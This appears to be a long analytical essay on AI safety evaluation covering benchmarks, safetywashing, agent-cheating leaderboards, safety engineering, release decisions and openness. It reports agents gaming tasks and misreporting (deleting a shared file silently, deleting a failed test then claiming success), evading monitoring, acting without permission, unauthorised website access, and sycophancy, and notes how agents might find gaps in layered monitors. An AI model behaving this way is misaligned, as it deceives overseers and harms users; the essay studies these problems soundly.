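On one benchmark, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. In WildChat, a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations, about 0.05% of queries concerned self-harm and 0.14% were hateful or toxic. At these rates, the model would comply with about 11 self-harm requests and 69 hateful or toxic ones in a million queries. Its failure rate is about twice as high for hateful or toxic requests, but the expected number of failures is about six times as high. Neither comparison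 shows which problem is worse, since that depends on what happens to the person who gets the answer.

For severity, they work through the legal cost of a model that reproduces copyrighted text. They start from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which failed 0.6% of the copyright items on a benchmark called HarmBench, and multiply by four more estimates:

- About 1% of queries try to get round a model's safeguards.
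- About 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit.
- A medium-sized service handles 3.6 million queries a year.
- A typical award of damages is about $31,600.

The product is about $14,000 a year, which Yu and colleagues round to $10,000. It is probably too high, because it counts every attempt to bypass the safeguards as a request for copyrighted text. But readers can see that assumption and replace it, which they can't do with a bare pass rate. The estimate also depends heavily on the size of the service. With the same model, a platform with a million daily users would face a bill at least a hundred times larger.

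Yu and colleagues' own trial benchmark covers American teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave answers rated below "good" 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they put OpenAI's share of teenage users at 59% and Anthropic's at 3%. A health official deciding where to act needs the estimate that includes popularity, while a parent choosing a chatbot needs one that leaves it out.

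Yu and colleagues also recommend that developers use a safety margin, as engineers do. They would treat the failure rate on a benchmark as the lowest plausible rate in use, then add an allowance for whatever the test missed.

### One name for several measurements

A safety score is hard to use if nobody can tell which other scores it can be compared with. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026 and records how each one calculates its results. Three report a "safety score". In one, it measures whether a model withholds forbidden information; in another, it gives equal weight to several aspects of safety for a particular user; and in the third, it is a weighted score for medical safety. Benchmarks also calculate "attack success rate" differently. Some count every successful attack, others count each strategy once, and others grade the harm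 in the answer.

A high refusal rate is good on a benchmark of harmful requests but bad on OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless ones. A model that refuses everything would score best on the first and worst on the second. The benchmark NESSiE avoids this problem by pairing its tasks. A model passes only if it withholds information from someone who shouldn't have it and also provides information to someone who should.

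Solanke argues from examples and acknowledges that a full count of the clashing names would strengthen the case. The figures on upkeep are firmer. The code repositories of 137 benchmarks had gone stale, and 165 benchmarks were in English only.

Most safety researchers measure progress by scores, as DARPA's contests did, but they have dropped the shared task and metric, which made the contests' scores comparable and were the part of the practice that worked best.

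### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Construct validity is a more basic problem, because a safety benchmark may be measuring something other than safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, suspected that many safety benchmarks simply measured how capable a model was. They tested this in four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and rescaled the scores so that every test had the same average and spread.
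2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This one combination accounted for about 71% of all the variation, and they took it as each model's capability score.
3. They adjusted every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.
4. They compared the order of the models on the two scores using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the orders match, 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

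For comparison, the ordinary tests of ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Several safety benchmarks scored higher than that:

| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
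| Discrim-Eval | Not discriminating in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power or doing harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |

A company could therefore train a bigger model, get a higher TruthfulQA score and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. It can happen even when a benchmark's makers try to prevent it. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a set of questions that give the model enough information to answer correctly. Its makers included them as a contrast to the real test, in which that information is missing, but Google DeepMind reported results on the contrast questions as a safety measure.

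The choice of formula can change what a test measures. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another gives every answer 99% confidence and is right 95% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident, but the second has the better Brier score, about 0.05 compared with 0.24, because the score also depends on accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

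A safety property can still matter when it correlates strongly with capability. If more capable models give fewer dangerous medical answers, patients are better off whatever caused the improvement. *Safetywashing* makes a good argument about where safety researchers should spend their effort, because they are less needed on problems that shrink as models grow. The negative correlations deserve more attention, since flattery got worse as models improved.

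The correlations could be considerably weaker among today's leading models, which are much closer in ability than the 26 models were. Those 26 ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open-weight models of early 2024, and almost any difficult test will separate strong models from weak ones across such a wide range.

More recent tests of AI agents do not show a simple link between cheating and ability. In July 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published results for five models on cybersecurity tasks. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the counts for three OpenAI models, each with 475 attempts. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67, GPT-5.5 in 54 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60. Differences of that size could easily be chance, so the rate looks roughly flat from one version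 to the next. But the risk could still grow without changing a pass/fail score. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warned that more capable models could find ways of cheating that do more harm and are harder to detect.

### What benchmark developers say

The people who build safety benchmarks know about many of these problems. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them, four in industry and one in academia, for about an hour each between November 2025 and January 2026. The developers hoped people would use their benchmarks to measure progress, compare models and hold companies to account, but mostly they did not know whether anyone used them. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether other developers had adopted it. Another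 thought companies publicised safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign".

For decisions about real products, the developers in industry relied on internal tests, records of user activity, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) instead of published benchmarks. They kept changing their own tests as the product and its users changed. Only one of the five had updated a published benchmark. That developer gave each dataset an expiry date because they assumed companies would soon train on any public prompt. Another had planned to maintain a benchmark but lost the incentive after receiving no feedback.

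The developers had different views on what to do when human judges disagree. One, who worked on mental health, held repeated training sessions because even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. Another thought a good benchmark should record the disagreement, because a stereotype in one country may mean little in another. If the second developer is right, reporting a single safety score means choosing whose judgement counts without showing that choice.

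Li and colleagues compare their results with *More than Marketing?* (Hardy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of people who use benchmarks in their work. In Li and colleagues' summary, those practitioners generally knew the limits of benchmarks and often found them insufficient for making decisions. Many built internal tests that they considered more relevant but rarely shared.

Five interviews can show that a situation exists, but not how common it is. Li and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts and social media, so the sample was not random. Even if a random sample of five had all agreed on some point, the true share of developers who agree could be as low as 48%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. People also like to appear competent in interviews, and someone who works in industry may prefer to describe the company's internal tests as thorough.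 The main finding is more believable because it agrees with Hardy and colleagues.

If it is right, the habit of measuring progress by score is weaker inside companies than published papers suggest. The pneumonia researchers also stopped choosing models by score once patients were involved. They published their reasons, but outsiders rarely see a company's internal tests, so they can't judge whether those tests are better than the benchmarks.

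### A public ranking of agents that cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a typical safety leaderboard, on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

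OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Even the lowest of these rates is high for a product used at scale. At these rates, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat 8,000 times in a million tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat 628,000 times. The uncertainty is also large. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, or 12,000 to 78,000 cheats in a million tasks.

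These figures are not forecasts. The scenarios presumably all offer some way to cheat, and many everyday tasks don't, so the real rate could be much lower. It could also be higher where agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents, which found that cheating spreads by example. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The 8,000 cheats might therefore come in clusters, with whole teams of agents cheating together. The total also doesn't measure severity, which could range from a skipped check to the loss of a hospital's records.

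Records of real use provide a rough comparison. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. Agents seriously overstated their success in about 2% of sessions, or roughly 170, and evaded monitoring in about another 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. These behaviours only partly overlap with what Gray Swan measures, so they can't confirm its rates, but they show that the problem also occurs outside tests.

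*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) lists estimates of cheating on cybersecurity tasks. They range from 0.3% to 37.1%, depending on what the researchers counted as cheating and how they checked for it.

Gray Swan's ranking matters most if cheating on small tasks predicts worse behaviour on important ones. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes that claim, and some evidence supports it. Faisal cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a successful cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. Both results suggest that the tendency carries over from one task to another, but neither gives a rate for high-stakes work.

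There is still a good case for ranking models on safety. Most public data on safety come from the developers, who each choose their own tests, so a buyer can't easily compare one company's claims with another's. Gray Swan gives all the models the same test. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be luck, though luck may explain the order of the models near the top. Customers can now see the embarrassing scores of the companies at the bottom, which gives those companies a reason to improve, but the tracker is too new to show whether they will.

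Gray Swan has also restored some of the discipline of DARPA's contests. It keeps the test items private, runs the tests itself and says it publishes every result. This makes it harder for a company to show only its best attempt, which Arena's rules allow. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it is not entirely neutral, because it also sells private evaluations to the developers it ranks.

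Developers under pressure from a ranking will improve whatever it measures, so the choice of test matters. Google's newest models were among the strongest on another of Gray Swan's benchmarks, which tests agents with hostile instructions hidden in material they read. A company that chose its agent by the cheating rate alone would have missed this result.

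## How much failure is accepted: machine learning compared with safety engineering

On Gray Swan's test, the best agent cheated in 0.8% of runs, a good result by AI standards. An engineer designing an aircraft's flight controls would aim for closer to one failure in a billion. The gap could come from a bad habit in machine learning, or it could exist just because most AI products can't cause a disaster like a plane crash.

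The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), written by a committee of American experts, concludes that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and very little contact with each other. This is expert judgement rather than a measurement of how either group behaves. The committee focused on physical systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid rather than on chatbots, although it accepted that chatbots can do harm too. Its numbers are therefore not a standard for ChatGPT.

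### 97% and one in a billion

The committee's main example compares the best image recogniser it cites, which gets 97.0% of ImageNet pictures right, with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion (99.9999999% success). It concluded that existing machine learning methods cannot close this gap alone.

The 97.0% figure, from a 2019 paper by Tan and Le, is generous because it appears to count an image as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. A car has to act on one guess, and the network's first guess was right only about 84% of the time.

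The two numbers also have different units. ImageNet errors are per image, while aviation's one in a billion is per flight hour and applies to catastrophic failures. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so a 3% error rate would mean 3,240 wrong labels an hour. One wrong label in a billion hours would require an error rate of about one in 100 trillion images.

That makes the gap look far wider than the committee's comparison does, but most of those errors would not matter. Mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as an error on ImageNet but makes no difference to a driver. A car that misses a pedestrian in one image also gets another image a thirtieth of a second later, though the model may well miss the pedestrian again because the two images are so similar. To compare the two figures properly, an engineer would have to know which errors lead to accidents, which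 a benchmark score does not measure.

### Averages, worst cases and limits on use

Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher on the committee, said that machine learning researchers have generally cared about average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where the danger is greatest (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one pedestrian detector is right 99.9% of the time by day and 91% of the time at night. If 90% of the test images show daylight, its average accuracy is 99.0%. A second detector is right 98% of the time in both conditions. The first would rank higher on a leaderboard, but at night it would miss more than four times as many pedestrians as the second.

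A safety engineer might still choose the first detector and forbid its use after dark, which would raise its accuracy to 99.9% without changing the model. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, told Frueh that safety engineers restrict where a system may operate until it is safe enough, while machine learning researchers try to build models that work everywhere. The committee gives the example of a self-driving car that operates only in daytime on dry freeways. General-purpose chatbots are at the opposite extreme, because their makers sell them for almost any task a user can describe.

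Accepting errors is sometimes reasonable. The National Academies committee calls a system safe when its risk is below what society will tolerate. Traffic lights can meet a lower reliability standard than flight controls, and by the same reasoning a film recommender does not need to be right 99.9999999% of the time. The Wright brothers accepted far more danger than an airline passenger would, and the committee warns that tolerating too little risk can hold back innovation.

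The committee also wants models to detect when they are likely to be wrong, so that a car can slow down or a person can take over. The 1996 cheque reader already had a simple version of this, since it could leave a cheque unread.

### How much testing one in a billion would take

A developer might hope to show by testing alone that a model meets aviation's standard. Suppose the model fails at a rate *p*, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*, which falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. So after *n* clean trials, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about

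3 / *n*

A safety benchmark with 300 prompts and no failures can rule out failure rates above 1%, but not lower ones. Ruling out rates above one in a billion takes three billion trials without a failure. If each trial is an hour of flight, a thousand aircraft flying continuously would need about 340 years. A single failure would raise the required total from three billion hours to about 4.7 billion.

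Three billion images are easier to get, since one camera could take them in a little over three years, but many of them would be nearly identical. The calculation works only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in which people will use the system. Even a perfect score on an enormous test set would reveal little about situations missing from it.

### Combining unreliable parts

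Engineers can reach very low failure rates by combining parts that fail for different reasons. The committee suggests adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to a car that recognises objects by camera. If six such layers each fail 3% of the time, and an accident happens only when all six fail together, the accident rate is

0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.00000000073

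or about 0.7 in a billion. By the earlier formula, 100 clean trials are enough to show that one layer fails less than about 3% of the time. So 600 trials seem to do the work of three billion.

This saving depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose that 1% of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables all six at once, such as a power cut. The accident rate is then at least 0.03 × 0.01, or 0.03%, which is about 400,000 times the rate with independent failures. Testing the whole system enough to rule out every such cause would again take billions of trials, so engineers have to examine the design for shared causes.

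AI companies also use layers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a "defense in depth" made up of alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment), safeguards that block some outputs, and monitoring. These layers may share more causes of failure than a camera and a radar do. If the monitor is a language model trained on similar text, wording that misleads the main model may also mislead the monitor. A capable agent might also deliberately search for a gap in each layer. Multiplying the layers' failure rates could therefore greatly underestimate the chance that they all fail together.

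### Hazard analysis

Looking for shared causes is one part of hazard analysis, in which engineers work out how a system could do harm before it does any. A long-established method for finding failures is failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA:

1. List everything that the system has to do.
2. For each function, list the ways it could go wrong.
3. Score each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe its effects would be, how often it is likely to happen, and how hard it would be to detect.
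4. Multiply the three scores and deal with the highest results first.

This method can also rank a rare catastrophe below a common nuisance. A catastrophe that scores 10, 1 and 3 gets a product of 30, while a nuisance that scores 2, 8 and 3 gets 48. Engineers still have to use judgement, but the catastrophe is at least on their list, whereas a pass rate doesn't show it.

System theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is a newer method that looks for dangerous interactions as well as broken parts. A team analysing an alarm for sepsis in premature babies might work like this:

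1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent, such as a baby's death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as an infection that nobody is treating.
2. It draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get. The program alerts doctors, doctors order tests, and managers decide whether to keep the program.
3. It asks how each action could be dangerous if someone took it wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all. A doctor might fail to order a test because the alarm was silent.
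4. It works out why that could happen. Perhaps the doctors have come to trust the alarm so much that they no longer look for early signs themselves.

In this example, a baby could die even if the program were as accurate as its benchmark score suggests. The same method might have helped the pneumonia team find the flaw in its data without relying on luck, because a diagram of that system would have included the doctors who sent asthmatics to intensive care.

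For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues introduced both methods to 30 people at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Most liked the structure, since their own practices varied from project to project, but doubted that their companies would adopt it. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Companies rewarded product teams for launching features and research teams for publishing papers, so both saw work on risks as a delay.

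They also did not know how to list the separate functions of a large model, or how to analyse a product with no defined use, and these objections had nothing to do with culture. They had no expertise in safety engineering and were giving first impressions after about five minutes' introduction to each method. They were already paid to think about risk, so their colleagues might have been less enthusiastic.

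*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) tried STPA on three real cases: a sepsis warning program for premature babies in the Netherlands, a program that sets insulin doses in Canada, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The sepsis program used a simple linear model and left the decision to a doctor. The insulin program, which learns by trial and error, was meant to act without human involvement.

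The main steps worked for all three, but the researchers had to adapt them to models whose workings are hard to inspect and whose outputs are hard to list in advance. They also had to deal with disagreement over what counts as harm, because people who all agree that a plane crash is a loss may disagree about whether a generated picture is harmful. The researchers found that STPA helped them spot hazards that build up from several small problems and trace each harm to someone who could reduce it.

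The researchers did the analysis themselves and judged it from their own experience, so the study shows that STPA is feasible for machine learning, but not that it prevents accidents. The insulin case also took monthly meetings over eight months, a long time for a company that updates its model every few weeks. Still, the results suggest that the technology is not the main obstacle to hazard analysis, at least for systems with a defined purpose.

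### The GPT-4o update

Release decisions show how much failure a company accepts when delay would hurt it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company thinks several changes combined to cause this, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

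In OpenAI's tests, the update generally scored well on evaluation datasets, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but the release process had no test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' concerns.

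The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

A trial on a small group was unlikely to reveal rare harm. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If an update seriously harmed one in a million of them, that would be about 500 people. A trial would need about three million users to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those people. If that person enjoyed the flattery and gave the response a thumbs-up, the rating would count in the model's favour.

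OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics looked good. This is the company's own account, and it includes no estimate of how many people the update harmed. But the testers' warnings are believable, because OpenAI had little to gain from inventing them.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

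In September 2026 OpenAI made the opposite choice and called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal. It was not always honest about what it had done, pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

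Beaumont's report for the Associated Press calls this a delay, while Zeff writes that OpenAI scrapped the release to concentrate on safer future models. Either way, OpenAI held back a more capable product because of how it behaved, as the company had promised to do after the GPT-4o mistake. This is evidence that AI developers can change their standards.

There are other explanations, however. Beaumont reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Releasing a less obedient model that week would have been awkward for any company, whether or not it cared about safety.

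It is also unclear how strict the standard was. Jain described the model's faults partly by comparison with its predecessor. Refusing to release a model that is worse than the last one is sensible, but this only compares models with each other, as a leaderboard does, and the last model may not have been safe enough either. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of highly capable models before deployment. People could interpret that phrase very differently, whereas a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours is more precise. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Its new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, so the company is spending money on some precautions.

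### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI justifies releasing models before it has found all their faults by appealing to iterative deployment, in which a company releases models in steps and uses what it learns from each to improve the next. OpenAI (2025) named iterative deployment as one basis of its safety framework in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that its tests would not catch everything and that "real-world use helps us spot problems and understand what matters most to users".

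The limits of testing partly support this. No laboratory can run trials on 500 million people, so some rare failures will appear only after release. Hazard analysis is also difficult for products that people can use for anything. For example, a benchmark could hardly have shown OpenAI how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The company says this was one of its biggest lessons from the episode, and that it had seen much less of this use a year before.

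But the argument holds only if the early failures are small and reversible. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, but it could not undo what users had done on the new version's advice. The release was also large, since a full rollout to ChatGPT reaches more people than most medical products ever do. To learn from failures without doing much harm, a company has to add users slowly enough to notice problems before they affect many people. OpenAI's planned "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try some models before launch, would partly do this. A gradual release is not enough for models with open weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

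Agents make the condition harder to meet because they act as well as advise. They can also do damage before release, and a careful release can't prevent serious harm that a model causes during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, gives two reasons for strengthening safeguards: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

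OpenAI seems to have accepted this. On the day that news of GPT-6.1 Astra broke, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI wants these documents to develop into safety cases, but calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. Under a definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a safety case uses evidence and organised reasoning to show that a particular use of a system is acceptably safe. An aircraft maker can specify in detail how its aircraft will be used, but the maker of a general-purpose model would first have to decide what people may not use it for.

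## Release records: who publishes code, models and safety findings

A safety case can convince outsiders only if they can see the evidence behind it. Machine learning researchers have a reputation for sharing everything, a custom they built in stages. AI companies have kept only some parts of that custom, so the evidence may not be easy to find.

### How the field became open

In October 2001 forty people announced their resignation from the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, the field's main journal. Jordan (2001) sent out their letter under the title *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. A university paid $1,050 a year for unrestricted access, and the authors received none of the money. The editors thought that charging for access kept the field's work from many possible readers. They backed the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), which had started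 the year before and put every article online for free.

In *Response to Machine Learning journal board resignation*, Holte (2001) replied for the old journal that its articles were already available electronically and that authors could now hand out copies themselves. These improvements had come within the previous year, so competition from the free journal may have helped bring them about. The resigning editors had argued only from cost and readership. They didn't consider whether a paper could help someone do harm, which fits the idea that research seemed harmless at the time.

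Sharing code took longer. In *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning*, Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues (2007) complained that researchers were not sharing their programs, and that the programs were therefore hard to use and worked badly together. They wanted a place to publish peer-reviewed software with a short article, so that programmers would get academic credit. JMLR opened a section for this the same year. In a blog post, *Open Source ML Software Track in JMLR* (2007), someone who had helped plan the section explained that resources follow recognition and citation.

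The habit of publishing code developed after the field's earliest days. Senior researchers had to campaign for it and create a reward for it, and the proportion of papers with code was still rising in 2024. Researchers also began posting preprints (papers put online before peer review) and later offering trained models for download.

By 2018 the custom was so strong that thousands of researchers refused to submit work to a new *Nature* journal on machine learning because readers would have to pay, as AI News (2018) reported. Thomas Dietterich, who had signed the 2001 letter and later served on the National Academies committee on safety-critical machine learning, published a statement against the journal. By then some supporters also thought that open research would help make AI safe.

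### Papers, code, weights and safety evidence

People often call a developer "open" or "closed", but a developer can publish any of these without the others:

- A paper explains the method and reports the results.
- Code lets other people repeat the training or run the model.
- Weights let other people run the trained model themselves and retrain it to behave differently.
- Safety evidence, such as a system card, helps outsiders judge what harm the model might do.

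Releasing weights carries the most direct risk of misuse, because the developer can't recall them or see what people do with them. Safety evidence is usually much less useful to an attacker, unless it explains how to bypass the safeguards.

### GPT-2

OpenAI broke with the custom on 14 February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It published a paper and a version of the model less than a tenth of the size. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement, warned that people could use such a model to write fake news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many groups could release such a model at first and to give the field time to discuss what to do.

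In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), Hugh Zhang wrote that OpenAI, by withholding the full GPT-2 model, was the first AI laboratory to refuse to open-source its work in the name of safety. Zhang accepted secrecy for weapons, but thought that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once the public knows about them. He argued that Photoshop had done little damage because everyone knows that photographs can be faked. He also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to be dangerous. In OpenAI's hand-picked sample, a story about unicorns, the animals had a single horn in one sentence and four in the next.

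The same magazine ran an opposing essay, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake media was easier to produce than ever and that people relied on social media for the truth more than ever. EFF, an American digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

Other researchers tried to show that the delay was pointless. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published it. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full model, although some of them also staged their releases. The developers of Grover, a similar model that writes fake news, also withheld its largest versions at first.

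OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI then reported what it and its partners had learned:

- Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August and 6.07 for the one released in May.
- Researchers on extremism retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.
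- A program could detect the full model's text about 95% of the time.
- OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

OpenAI thought a 95% detection rate was too low for a detector to be used alone, and arithmetic supports this. Suppose one text in 100 is machine-written and the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human writing. Of 10,000 texts, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five in every six flagged texts would be human-written.

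The lack of misuse doesn't settle who was right. GPT-2 may never have been dangerous, as Zhang thought, or the delay may have discouraged people who would have misused it. OpenAI also admitted that it couldn't know about every threat. The episode was more useful as a precedent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed, somebody had to create them. OpenAI changed its release practice before anyone had shown that a language model had done serious harm, whereas other industries have often waited for an accident.

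### Open and closed models in 2026

American companies now keep most of the strongest models on their own computers and sell access to them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the four highest-ranked models on a widely used index on 1 September were closed, and the next four had open weights. Mozilla estimates that open models become able to do tasks of a given length about four months after closed ones do.

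Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. These figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they probably overstate open models' share of all use. Mozilla, which advocates open AI, acknowledges in its report that "open" usually means only that the weights can be downloaded. None of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with full information about the training data.

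In spring 2026 Anthropic used a newer kind of restricted release, giving its Mythos model to only a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release. Less than three months later it released a public version, Fable 5 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The safeguards may have improved quickly, or the first judgement may have been too cautious. Competition may also have hurried the decision.

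The November 2026 versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, but organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. If Fable's safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, an older, less capable model usually answers it instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI also restricted its cybersecurity model to vetted users that week, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026).

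OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, publishing larger versions over time. Anthropic restricts access by user and by subject, so most people get nearly all of the model's abilities at once. A company can restrict access this way only while it runs the model itself. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI tried to stage the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion by offering it online before publishing the weights. Somebody leaked the weights after 12 days.

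### How well developers document their models

A model's weights don't show how its developer made it. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents for 41 model releases against 24 requirements about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 requirements on average. The other 14, whose developers also shared training code and substantial information about the data, averaged 16.07. Part of this gap follows from how the groups were defined, since developers had to share more for a release to be in the second group.

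Documentation has also tended to get worse. Islam and Zaman compared each release with its predecessor in the same family, and the score fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's first three releases scored 6 each, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. Meta listed the data sources for its first Llama model and how much it used of each, but gave no equivalent list for later models.

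Some of this decline may reflect poor record-keeping rather than secrecy, because a new release lost credit if its documents didn't explicitly carry over information from an earlier one. A language model proposed the initial scores, and both researchers checked them. The second researcher could see the existing answers, so nobody knows how often two independent readers would have agreed.

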